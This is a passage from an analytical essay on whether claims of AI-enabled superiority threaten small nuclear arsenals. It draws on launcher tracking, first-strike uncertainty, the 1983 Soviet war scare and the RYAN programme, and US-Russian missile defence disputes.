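Most of these arguments are qualitative. MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, quantified one part of the problem, the use of radar satellites to track truck-mounted missile launchers. MacDonald designed satellite constellations and ran repeated random simulations to see how often they would detect a launcher. He then worked out the area in which each launcher might be and how an attacker would cover it with warheads, for one opponent as strong as the attacker and one weaker.

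Tracking the launchers took at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars, but the system was still vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or that states already had. Lalwani described several from a later paper by MacDonald. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys that look and behave like launchers, or attack satellites in a crisis to open gaps in coverage. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023), a summary of a 2023 talk, adds that other scholars had greatly underestimated how hard launchers are to track because they implicitly assumed that states would operate them badly.

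If Pimpale is right about costs, the price of the satellites might fall from a few hundred billion dollars to a few tens of billions, which the United States could afford. But cheaper satellites would not by themselves see through netting or distinguish a good decoy from a launcher. It therefore matters more whether AI could defeat these countermeasures than whether it could cut the price. MacDonald's work is good evidence that tracking launchers by radar is harder than Lieber and Press supposed, but his remedies protect launchers on the road better than those in a garrison. A small state that kept its launchers moving constantly would wear out the vehicles and their crews and run a higher risk of accidents.

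Chinese specialists had reached a similar view before the recent advances in AI. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could track China's DF-31 missiles continuously if China took countermeasures. Li still thought the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the United States had so many warheads to use against them.

### First-strike uncertainty

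For decades, China relied more on an attacker's doubts than on an assured ability to retaliate. Wu Riqiang, then at Renmin University in Beijing, calls this first-strike uncertainty, which he defines as the probability that a state striking first will suffer nuclear retaliation. The American scholar Devin Hagerty introduced the term in writing about India and Pakistan. He thought a defender only had to plant "a seed of doubt" in the minds of the attacker's leaders about whether they could destroy all of its weapons.

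Wu contrasts this with assured retaliation, in which some weapons would survive even a surprise attack on forces at their normal level of alert. A state can achieve this with a very large arsenal, a quiet submarine always at sea, silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or truck-mounted missiles that constantly move at random. A state with none of these can make retaliation possible but not assured.

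China's early leaders accepted this. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the weapons programme, wanted "the rudimentary means of counter strike", and Wu takes "rudimentary" to mean that Nie expected retaliation to be possible but not assured. Crews kept missiles underground and planned to disperse them when a crisis gave warning. The launchers were poorly suited to hiding, because a DF-21 launch unit had six vehicles and Chinese missiles could fire only from sites surveyed in advance.

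A later study, Wu's *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled a Soviet nuclear attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in each of the three years, so Wu concluded that China's standard for an effective deterrent was very low. His seminar *Merits of Uncertainty* related this low standard to China placing political control of its weapons above their survival and relying partly on the taboo against nuclear use.

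The Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's example of American superiority, also gave attackers reason to doubt that they could destroy mobile missiles. The coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but Wu reports that there was no evidence they destroyed any mobile launchers. He argues that even imperfect concealment can deter an attacker who does not know how imperfect it is.

Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, joked that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, though it took 95% to reassure the Europeans. He was talking about American willingness to retaliate, but the same figure can illustrate how hard a disarming strike could be. If a 5% risk of retaliation deters an attacker, the attacker must be 95% sure of destroying every launcher. That requires a 99.5% chance of destroying each launcher if there are ten, or 99.95% if there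 are a hundred.

Wu did not settle on a number. He criticised Lieber and Press for assuming perfect American intelligence in a 2006 article that argued the United States could disarm China. He also rejected Avery Goldstein's view that uncertainty is enough to deter, arguing that the chance of retaliation might be too low to frighten anyone.

A claim that AI will be able to find every missile directly threatens a small arsenal's ability to deter attack. Deterrence depends on what the attacker's leaders believe, so it can fail if they become certain that they can find every missile, even if they are wrong. The claim is also hard for the defender to refute, because China would have to reveal a launcher's location to prove that the United States had overlooked it. Aschenbrenner's conjecture about disarming a rival could worry a Chinese planner who wondered whether a future US president might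 believe something similar, even though it was not evidence of a working sensor.

Lalwani argued that if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with "100% certainty", a president would probably doubt that it had detected every countermeasure. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* is more pessimistic. Like Ding and Jiang, the association expects leaders under stress to trust machines too much, even though AI systems are known for sounding confident when they are wrong.

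An attacker might also strike without being certain of destroying every weapon. Winter-Levy explained that American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, although many academics think that even a few surviving weapons would make an attack pointless. If Chinese planners believe that the American government could tolerate one or two nuclear explosions, they can't count on its slight doubt about destroying their last few missiles to deter an attack.

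*PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a survey by the American research organisation CNA, reports that Chinese writers, arguing from their country's weaker position, hold that the stronger side must not undermine the weaker side's second strike. If it does, they argue, the weaker side has to improve its forces and an arms race follows. Most of them did not think China needed as many weapons as the United States, provided both sides remained vulnerable. A declared goal of decisive military advantage conflicts with that rule even before anyone builds a new weapon. However, China's arsenal has grown since Wu's study and now depends less on doubt alone.

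### North Korea

North Korea has far more to lose than China if its few weapons stop deterring attacks. Fearon points out that its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of the United States', and that its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it, but North Korea's weapons now make it quite secure against invasion.

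The secret Pentagon programme that Ding and Jiang cited is aimed partly at those weapons. *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program*, a notice from the US Defense Department information service DSIAC, describes rising spending on AI to anticipate launches and to track and target mobile launchers "in North Korea and elsewhere". North Korea is also the most plausible target for American missile defence. Winter-Levy mentioned a possible system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles but certainly not Russia's.

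North Korea's leader has sole authority over its nuclear forces, so killing him or cutting him off from them could disable the whole arsenal. Calculations that treat each launcher's survival as independent leave out this risk. In September 2022, North Korea's parliament passed a law meant to remove the incentive for such an attack. If hostile forces endanger the nuclear command and control system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance. It also allows leaders to use nuclear weapons if they judge that an attack on themselves or the nuclear forces is imminent.

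The law does not specify how a strike would be launched "automatically", and officers with standing orders could carry it out without a computer making the decision. The provision has a precedent in the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which was designed to trigger retaliation if an attack had destroyed the country's leadership. Such a threat deters only if the weapons survive and the orders reach them, so it does not protect launchers that an attacker has already found.

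North Korea wrote the law before the American declarations of 2024–26, so it was not a response to them. South Korea had for years openly planned to strike the North's leaders in a war. But the law makes a mistaken belief about AI more dangerous. If North Korean officers thought an American system had entered their command network, they might treat a power cut or a software fault as the start of an attack, and the law would require them to respond without waiting.

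North Korea also has reasons for confidence. Its missiles can reach South Korea and Japan without passing the interceptors that protect the American mainland, and Fearon notes that Seoul is dangerously exposed even to conventional missiles. A country worried about the mainland defences could in principle put a warhead into low orbit and bring it in from the south. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) argues that such a weapon could fly under the current American system and increase confidence in a second strike, though a radar in Florida would see it and interceptors on ships might reach it.

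### Pakistan and India

Pakistan's main nuclear rival is India, so an American boast about AI threatens it less directly. Pakistan's main concern is whether India could find its launchers. The two have nuclear arsenals of similar size, but India has much larger conventional forces, and Pakistan reserves the option of using nuclear weapons first to offset them. Missiles would take only minutes to fly between the countries, which leaves little time to check a warning.

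Pakistan has recent cause to worry about attacks on its nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association states that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during the countries' 2025 war. India's intentions are disputed. Its forces hit Nur Khan air base, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's arsenal, but an Indian air force officer denied striking a reported nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills. Pakistani planners have to consider that a conventional strike near such places could be the first stage of an attempt to disarm the country.

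American AI could help India in its rivalry with Pakistan. In 2020 the United States agreed to share maps and satellite data with India, which can improve the accuracy of Indian missiles. If the United States developed software that picked launchers out of satellite images, Pakistan would have to consider whether India might get the software, or just its results. Pakistani officials have also long suspected that the United States might try to seize their nuclear weapons in an emergency, and better American tracking would make that easier. Pakistan therefore has reasons to be alarmed by American claims about AI, but this is not evidence that it has been.

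Hagerty's study of the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan may reassure both governments. Neither country had a large or well-developed nuclear force, yet he thought that uncertainty about destroying all of the other's weapons was enough to deter either from striking first. That uncertainty would weaken if India's leaders came to believe they had an AI that could account for all of Pakistan's launchers.

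### Britain and France

Britain and France present so few targets that they would be among the most nervous nuclear powers if nothing else mattered. Each has four submarines that carry nuclear missiles and aims to keep at least one at sea at all times. France also has air-launched nuclear weapons, but Britain relies on its submarines alone. Because submarines in port are easy targets, a surprise attack could leave Britain with only one submarine able to retaliate. The attacker's chance of complete success would then equal its chance of finding and sinking that submarine.

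That chance is very small. Missile submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. Winter-Levy cited a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects them to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Keeping one quiet submarine at sea is one of Wu's four routes to assured retaliation, so Britain and France depend less on an attacker's doubts than China did.

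Britain has also prepared for the loss of its government. Each submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may order retaliation. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. North Korea's law addresses the same danger, but a British commander can wait for evidence because the submarine is hard to find.

Britain and France are calm about American AI mainly because the United States is their ally, and Britain's submarines carry American-built Trident missiles. When an American official promises military dominance, British and French leaders expect that dominance to protect their countries. An American method for tracking submarines would expose theirs as well as Russia's, but they do not expect the United States to attack them. They would have much more reason for alarm if Russia announced that its AI could detect submarines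 throughout the oceans.

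## What does the 1983 Soviet war scare show about talk of superiority?

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, so it did not have to rely, as China then did, on an attacker doubting that a first strike would destroy its whole arsenal. Some Soviet leaders nevertheless feared an American first strike. American officials talked about prevailing in a nuclear war, but the United States was also preparing new missiles for Europe and sending ships and aircraft close to Soviet borders. The case is a guide to AI only if we can tell whether the talk or the military activity alarmed Moscow.

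### From a secret alert to a public scare

The fear began before Ronald Reagan took office. In February 1980 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, gave a gloomy account of American policy to Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence. According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer 1997), a study published by the CIA, Wolf recalled Andropov citing statements by President Carter, Brzezinski and Pentagon spokesmen, all saying that a nuclear first strike could be justified in some circumstances.

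In March 1981, two months into Reagan's presidency, Andropov told KGB officers that they must not miss American preparations for a nuclear strike. He repeated the order in May, with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, present. The resulting search was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, published both speeches from KGB files in Ukraine.

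American forces had started probing Soviet defences in mid-February 1981. Fighter-bombers flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute, at irregular intervals to unsettle the Soviets more. That summer a fleet of 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships kept radio silence, sent false radar signals and passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain undetected. Four of the ships then spent nine days near the Kola Peninsula, an important Soviet military region. An official historian of the US National Security Agency later wrote that such operations were "calculated to induce paranoia" and had done so.

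American rhetoric became harsher in 1982. In May The New York Times reported on a leaked Pentagon planning document, the Defense Guidance, which required American forces to be able to "prevail" in a long nuclear war. In June Reagan predicted that freedom would leave Marxism-Leninism on the "ash-heap of history", and in March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, complained to allied leaders in January 1983 about American claims that it was possible to survive and win a protracted nuclear conflict. He told them it was hard to distinguish blackmail from "a genuine readiness to take the final step".

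NATO was preparing to station American Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983, in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at western Europe. The KGB calculated that a Pershing II would arrive four to six minutes after launch. The United States announced a range of 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists estimated 2,500. Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet defence minister, told his allies that the missiles were for a "decapitation strike", an attack on the leaders who would order retaliation.

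On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down ballistic missiles from the ground and from space. He thought it might take 20 years or more to develop. Four days later, Andropov called it a bid to disarm the Soviet Union and accused Reagan of inventing new plans to start a nuclear war and win it. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, privately told an American journalist that modern weapons depended on computers, and that American children played with computers while some offices in his own ministry had none. He thought the Soviet Union could not equal the quality of American arms "for a generation or two".

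In early April American naval aircraft flew over Soviet-held islands in the Kuril chain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Moscow fired air defence officers for failing to respond and kept units across the Far East on maximum alert through the summer. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. American intelligence agencies eventually agreed that the Soviet forces had probably not known it was an airliner, but the US government never withdrew its charge of deliberate murder. In a secret memorandum to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, the KGB and the defence ministry called the flight an American provocation. Andropov declared at the end of September that recent events had "completely" dispelled any illusion that American policy might improve.

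On 26 September the Soviet satellite warning system reported a mass launch of American missiles. It gave at most 25 minutes' warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, immediately judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his decision.

In NATO's annual Able Archer exercise, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, Miles (2021) recounts that the planners had imagined a war that began in Yemen and spread to Europe. The White House had kept Reagan and other senior figures out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland nevertheless went on heightened alert.

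### How RYAN worked and why it exaggerated the threat

The KGB assumed that even a secret decision to attack would require meetings and preparations that an observer could notice. In February 1983 it cabled its stations abroad that an attack would probably be disguised as manoeuvres or training. It wanted early warning so that the Soviet Union would have time to act. The cable used the phrase "retaliatory measures", but Fischer infers from the insistence on very early warning that the KGB meant a pre-emptive strike.

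Some of the signs they asked for were sensible, such as activity at missile depots, but others were much less so. Officers in London had to watch the price of donated blood, though British donors give it for free, and look for a mass slaughter of cattle. Planners also considered museums closing to move their collections and unusually full car parks at government offices.

Fischer traces this method to the German invasion of 1941. Stalin had received many accurate warnings and explained them away, so his successors preferred to assume the worst. Stalin had also looked for indirect signs that an enemy could not fake. Soviet military intelligence monitored mutton prices in occupied Europe because it expected the German army to need sheepskin coats for a winter campaign. But Hitler expected to win by autumn, so he did not order the coats.

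RYAN's reporting rules made false alarms more likely. Stations had to report at least every two weeks, and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, recalled that they had to pass on alarming information even if they did not believe it. Moscow could then treat the reports as confirming the fear that had led it to ask for them. Gordievsky thought reports from London in the summer of 1983 might have had this effect. Another former KGB officer, Yuri Shvets, wrote that RYAN material went into the Politburo's daily briefing books.

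Such a system can produce alarm even in peacetime. The final list had 292 indicators. Suppose each has a 1% chance of looking abnormal in any fortnight for an innocent reason, independently of the others. On average, about three will look abnormal each fortnight, and there is a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^292) that at least one will. If officers report only the abnormal ones, their superiors will receive new evidence of war preparations almost every fortnight.

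The KGB also wanted a computer to combine the evidence. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, which produced an estimate that Soviet power had fallen to 45% of American power by 1984. That figure measured relative strength, so it was not evidence that the United States intended to attack.

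The historian Simon Miles doubts that anyone relied on this system in 1983. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) describes RYAN as a research project whose staff were still arguing over the indicators and did not settle the list until 1986. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told Wolf in October 1983 that the "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be made. But according to East German records of their talks that month, Kryuchkov also said that some KGB officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks. The Soviet leadership was therefore unlikely to launch missiles on the basis of an unfinished computer program, but it could still have read alarming reports written by people.

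### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack in November 1983?

Gordievsky was the first to tell the West that Able Archer had frightened Moscow. He remembered a telegram of 8 or 9 November that wrongly reported an alert at American bases and gave a countdown to a surprise attack as one of several possible explanations. American intelligence agencies were not persuaded. A CIA analysis from December 1983, published by the National Security Archive, held that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war, and two estimates in 1984 likewise treated Soviet war talk as propaganda.

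In January 1989, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, a former head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, wrote a letter about an alert that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had begun on 2 November 1983. The State Department later reprinted the letter in an *Editorial Note*. According to the letter, each regiment was to arm one squadron. If the order covered the whole force, at least 108 aircraft were ready to attack at 30 minutes' notice. One squadron asked to fly without its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight problem, which suggested to his analysts that it was loading weapons it had never carried before.

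Perroots's commander asked him whether to raise American readiness, and he advised waiting. He first saw a report in December that Soviet air units in Poland had also prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known this at the time.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board then investigated. Its staff read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. In February 1990 the board concluded that Soviet leaders had thought an American first strike increasingly likely, perhaps under cover of an exercise. Jones and colleagues list the board's evidence, which included helicopters carrying nuclear weapons to Soviet units and a halt to almost all flying from 4 to 10 November. The board criticised the 1984 estimates for offering one confident answer when the evidence was contradictory. It wrote that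 Soviet commanders "may have been seriously concerned" about Able Archer, but that the depth of their concern was hard to judge.

Miles objects that the board relied on Western sources and that the claim that war was near rests mostly on Gordievsky. He found much calmer reactions in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies. East German officers knew the exercise script in advance and told their superiors that it did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. A well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo spent its next two meetings mainly on domestic business. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, although the flying halt that Jones and colleagues describe lasted a day longer. Miles counts Vojtech Mastny's 2009 article *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* among earlier work that rejected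 the idea that disaster had been close.

Petrov's false alarm supports Miles's argument to some extent. Miles reasons that commanders who constantly expected an attack would have challenged an officer who dismissed a warning so quickly. But the satellite system was only a year old, so the General Staff may have accepted Petrov's decision because it distrusted the equipment, whatever it thought of American intentions.

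The National Security Archive has evidence of greater concern. Eight days after the exercise, Ustinov wrote in Pravda, the party newspaper, that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression. Many Soviet officers knew Able Archer only as part of a longer series called Autumn Forge, so their failure to remember its name proves little. The archive also notes that Andropov was governing from his hospital bed, where advisers could have discussed the exercise without the Politburo's minutes recording it. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits.

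Both sides quote General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces. Miles cites his statement that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise, not planning a nuclear strike. In the archive's fuller version, Yesin adds that they could not completely rule one out. He also recalls that his forces went on combat alert but did not come close to launching.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. The archive found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, and Miles accepts that Soviet leaders were anxious about American superiority. The evidence supports the view that the Soviet military took limited precautions in November and that Soviet leaders had a longer-lasting fear of where American policy was heading, but not that they were about to start a war.

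Much of that longer-lasting fear concerned nuclear command and control. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long have argued that Soviet leaders doubted their ability to retaliate was secure, partly because they feared for their command system. Several Soviet officials later described such fears. Sergei Tarasenko of the foreign ministry remembered a secret KGB paper from late 1983 according to which the United States could disable the Soviet system by striking its command centres. Vitalii Kataev, who advised the party on the defence industry, thought the Pershings could only be aimed at the leadership in Moscow, because most Soviet missiles were out of the Pershings' range. If he was right, even a huge arsenal would have done little to reassure Soviet leaders.

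### What words did and what deployments did

The Soviet responses differ in kind, and in how firmly the evidence connects them to particular American words or acts.

| American words or acts | Soviet response | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Carter officials' statements about a first strike | Andropov cited them in private in 1980 | Wolf's recollection |
| Air and naval probes from February 1981 | RYAN began that spring | Timing only |
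| Claims that a nuclear war could be won | Andropov complained to allies in January 1983 | His own words |
| Planned Pershing II deployment | The KGB made RYAN urgent in February 1983 | The cable named the missile |
| Missile defence speech, March 1983 | Andropov accused Reagan of planning a first strike | His reply four days later |
| Flights over the Kurils, April 1983 | Air defence units went on alert | A formal protest and the dismissal of officers |
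| Able Archer, November 1983 | Air units went on alert | American intelligence reports, though the motive is disputed |

American statements mostly drew Soviet statements in reply, while missiles, flights and exercises led to intelligence orders and military alerts. This suggests that these actions mattered more than the statements. Fischer also thinks that Soviet leaders were responding to more than "verbal taunts", and he notes that RYAN began before Reagan's policies had taken shape. Miles cites a similar view from Soviet specialists on the United States, who believed in 1985 that American policy would have been much the same if Carter had won a second term.

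But the distinction is blurry. The KGB raised the alarm about the Pershings months before they were deployed, so it was responding to a plan. The Soviet Union had good reason to believe the plan, which had a date, a budget and an actual missile. Reagan's missile defence speech described something that did not exist, but he was already increasing military spending. Warsaw Pact planners imagined the two combined, with accurate new American missiles destroying most Soviet weapons and a defence system stopping the rest.

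Words also affected how Soviet leaders interpreted American actions. Reagan used the shooting down of the airliner to condemn the whole Soviet system and to seek money for the new MX missile. Soviet leaders already suspected a plot, and this campaign seemed to confirm it. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled Andropov telling him that Reagan was "unpredictable" and to expect anything from him. A calmer president might have flown the same missions and deployed the same missiles without giving that impression, though Andropov's fears about Carter suggest that some suspicion would have remained.

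Soviet leaders also had their own motives for stressing the danger. The CIA staff who answered Perroots's letter suggested that Andropov may have exaggerated the threat to win military support for his rise to power. Fischer thinks the government was preparing its people for higher defence spending and delays in improving living standards. He thinks the leaders felt the fear themselves and also exploited it.

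### Reagan's change of tone

Reagan had not expected the Soviet leaders to fear him. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack them. When a CIA survey in 1984 described their fears, he asked Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, "Do you suppose they really believe that?" He did not see how they could. In 1951 Butterfield had described this same failure to recognize an adversary's fear.

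In a televised speech on 16 January 1984, Reagan called for a better working relationship with Moscow. He imagined a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple, Jim and Sally, and finding that they had much in common.

McFarlane denied in 1988 that the war scare had prompted this speech, whether through Gordievsky's reports or the Soviet campaign. He said Reagan had long planned to build up American strength in his first term and turn to diplomacy in his second. Fischer gives more weight to the coming election, because polls showed that voters disliked Reagan's anti-Soviet language. Reagan's diary shows that he was thinking about Soviet fears before the speech, so they may have influenced its wording even if the policy was older. His best-known reaction came too late to have caused the speech. He called the events "really scary" in June 1984, after reading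 a CIA memorandum about Soviet preparations.

The softer tone had little immediate effect on Soviet precautions. That spring, apparently for the first time since the Second World War, the army did not send its trucks to help with the harvest. In September the KGB's chairman again told his staff that their most important task was not to miss a nuclear strike. RYAN continued until November 1991, long after relations had improved. Institutional habit partly explains why the precautions continued, but their persistence also fits Yoder's argument that reassurance is harder than showing resolve.

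### Would claims about AI have the same effect?

The American statements of 1982 and 1983 were more directly threatening than most recent ones about AI. The Defense Guidance was about nuclear war, and Reagan commanded the forces that would have fought one. No recent speaker on AI has both discussed nuclear war and held that kind of authority, so 1983 would be a close guide only if China or Russia assumed that Hegseth intends to carry out the scenario Aschenbrenner describes.

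Declarations of AGI supremacy would also need something comparable to the Pershing missile to cause a similar scare. The KGB knew roughly where and when the Pershings would arrive and how fast they would fly, so the danger was concrete and its officers had something to look for. An AI model has no flight time, and a claim that it may one day find submarines gives nobody a reason to launch within six minutes. On the other hand, the two sides could not agree on the range of a missile, and they would find it much harder to agree on what a secret AI system could do. A government seeking reassurance would have nothing comparable to missiles to count.

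The Soviet leadership was unusually ready to believe the worst. Its older members had lived through the German invasion of 1941, the Soviet economy was falling behind, and Dobrynin thought Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he served who expected a surprise attack. China has no memory of a failed warning on that scale and has a large AI industry of its own, but its smaller arsenal gives it more reason to fear a first strike. Russia is closer to the Soviet case, since its officials already fear falling behind in military AI.

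A modern RYAN could have the same flaw as the original. Today's AI could process the 40,000 factors that strained Soviet computers and read far more reports, but its conclusions would still be biased if officers passed on only the alarming signs. A rival's fear might also be hard to detect. American analysts had Soviet speeches, intercepted messages and a spy in the KGB's London station, and they still disagreed for years about whether Moscow was afraid. Beijing's mild public replies to American talk of superintelligence are weaker evidence of what it fears than any of those sources.

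The closest parallel to declared goals of AGI supremacy is the Soviet fear of being gradually overtaken. Andropov told the East German security minister in July 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without fighting, though he added, "Maybe I am wrong." In January 1984 Jack Matlock, the White House's Soviet specialist, similarly wrote that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate clash but were very nervous about "a decisive shift in the balance of military power" five to ten years later.

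## Why did American reassurances about missile defence fail?

The missile defence that alarmed Andropov in 1983 had not been built, and a treaty prohibited the United States from deploying a nationwide system. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave that treaty, and assured Russia that it was not the target. Vladimir Putin publicly agreed that Russia was safe. The Bush and Obama administrations then repeatedly told Moscow that their interceptors were meant to stop missiles from other countries. In March 2018 Putin nevertheless presented a series of new nuclear weapons to the Russian parliament and called them a response to the withdrawal.

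### What the ABM Treaty limited

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend two small areas each, one around the capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles. Each area could have at most 100 interceptors, and a country's two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not form a regional defence. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States chose a missile base at Grand Forks, North Dakota.

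The negotiators also wanted to stop either country from laying the groundwork for a nationwide defence system, according to a summary of the *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. The treaty banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers, and it banned launchers that could reload quickly. Early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outwards so that they could not help defend the interior. Each government used its own satellites and sensors to check the other's compliance.

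Limits on defences were meant to preserve mutual vulnerability. The Congressional Research Service explained the reasoning in *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions*. If one country could protect its people, its rival would need more missiles to be sure that enough would survive a first strike and get through the defences. Without such defences, both countries could cut their arsenals and still be able to retaliate. Defences around missile silos caused less concern because they protected a country's ability to retaliate.

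The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not end the arms race. Both countries kept to its limits on defence but enlarged their arsenals by putting several warheads on each missile. Reagan later proposed seeking stability by building up defences instead, so that both sides could defeat a first strike, and he offered to share the technology.

### Bush's assurance and Putin's mild reply

Bush announced the withdrawal on 13 December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September. In remarks the White House published as *President Discusses National Missile Defense* (2001), he said the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against "future terrorist or rogue state missile attacks". He repeated a pledge to cut American deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. He also said he and Putin had agreed the decision would not undermine "our new relationship or Russian security".

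Putin's statement that day, *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), was mild. He called the withdrawal "a mistake" but said it "does not threaten Russia's national security", because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences. He asked for a formal agreement on deep cuts in warheads. In May 2002 he and Bush signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which limited each country to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads.

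In 1991 the Soviet Union warned that it would leave START, the first treaty to reduce strategic nuclear arms, if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. The Congressional Research Service points out that Russia stayed in START when the United States later withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Russia abandoned START II, but that treaty had never entered into force.

This history does not fit the usual account, in which the withdrawal started a new arms race. Russia's president would have had little reason to tell Russians they were safe if he had seen an immediate danger. One explanation is that Russia had nothing to fear yet, since the United States placed its first five long-range interceptors in Alaska only in 2004. Relations were also unusually good after 11 September, and Russia was too weak to prevent the withdrawal, which gave its president a reason to play down the withdrawal's importance.

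Putin did complain at the time. He told the Financial Times that Russia had been ready to amend the treaty but that "nothing specific was given to us", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Takes High Road Over ABM Pact Withdrawal*. The Arms Control Association reported him as saying that Washington would discuss only how "to jointly leave this treaty". By 2004 he was announcing successful tests of a hypersonic weapon that could change course in flight. His calm words in 2001 were therefore a poor guide to the weapons Russia would soon be developing.

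### Interceptors in Poland

The dispute sharpened in early 2007, when the Bush administration formally proposed a European defence against Iranian missiles. The plan, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Long-Range Ballistic Missile Defense in Europe* (2010), called for ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. In April Putin announced that Russia would suspend observing a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, said it was "purely ludicrous" to think that ten interceptors threatened the "Soviet strategic deterrent", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia takes harder line in missile row with US*.

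Russian generals threatened to target the sites, and Putin compared them to the American medium-range missiles deployed in Europe in the 1980s. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, found both governments' claims unreasonable in *The U.S. and Russia's "ludicrous" missile defense rhetoric* (2007). Rice was right that ten interceptors were no danger to an arsenal as large as Russia's. An article from the Arms Control Association agreed, but argued that Moscow had to assume many more would follow.

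In 2009, Barack Obama replaced the plan with one that would begin with slower SM-3 interceptors on ships and later add faster versions, some of them on land. Russia welcomed the change at first but then objected to the new plan too. Russia was most worried about the SM-3 IIB, which the Pentagon hoped to deploy in 2020 and which would have some ability to stop intercontinental missiles.

The United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty that reduced their nuclear forces, in April 2010 without settling their dispute over missile defence. They recognised in the preamble that offensive and defensive arms were related, and agreed that existing defences did not undermine either side's missiles. Russia added a statement that the treaty could survive only if the United States refrained from building up its missile defences, while the United States added its own statement that it would keep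 improving them.

In 2011 each side looked for terms the other might accept. The table draws on Collina's *Missile Defense Cooperation Stalls* and the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russia Missile Defense Talks Deadlock*.

| Proposal | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A joint system in which both sides would control the decision to fire | Russia | NATO said it could not "outsource" its defence |
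| A legally binding guarantee that NATO would not aim at Russian missiles | Russia | NATO refused |
| A speed limit of 3.5 kilometres per second and a cap of 100 to 300 interceptors | Russia | No agreement. NATO planned more than 500, some of them faster |
| Russian experts at missile tests, joint exercises and two joint centres | NATO | Russia called the offer insufficient |
| Exchange of early-warning data | Obama administration | 39 Republican senators demanded a written promise not to share it |

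In December 2011 the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, said that the Americans had been "utterly candid" about refusing to sign anything binding, according to TASS's *Medvedev says Obama refuses to sign legally binding agreements on missile defence*. He had already threatened to station missiles in Kaliningrad, next to Poland, and to leave New START. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, insisted that the system was "frankly about Iran". But Ivo Daalder, the American ambassador to NATO, said the United States would deploy every phase "whether Russia likes it or not", and Riedy (2011) quotes him describing Russia as "quite hung up" on a written guarantee.

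The United States cancelled the SM-3 IIB in 2013, which removed the interceptor that Russia had feared most. Russia kept objecting.

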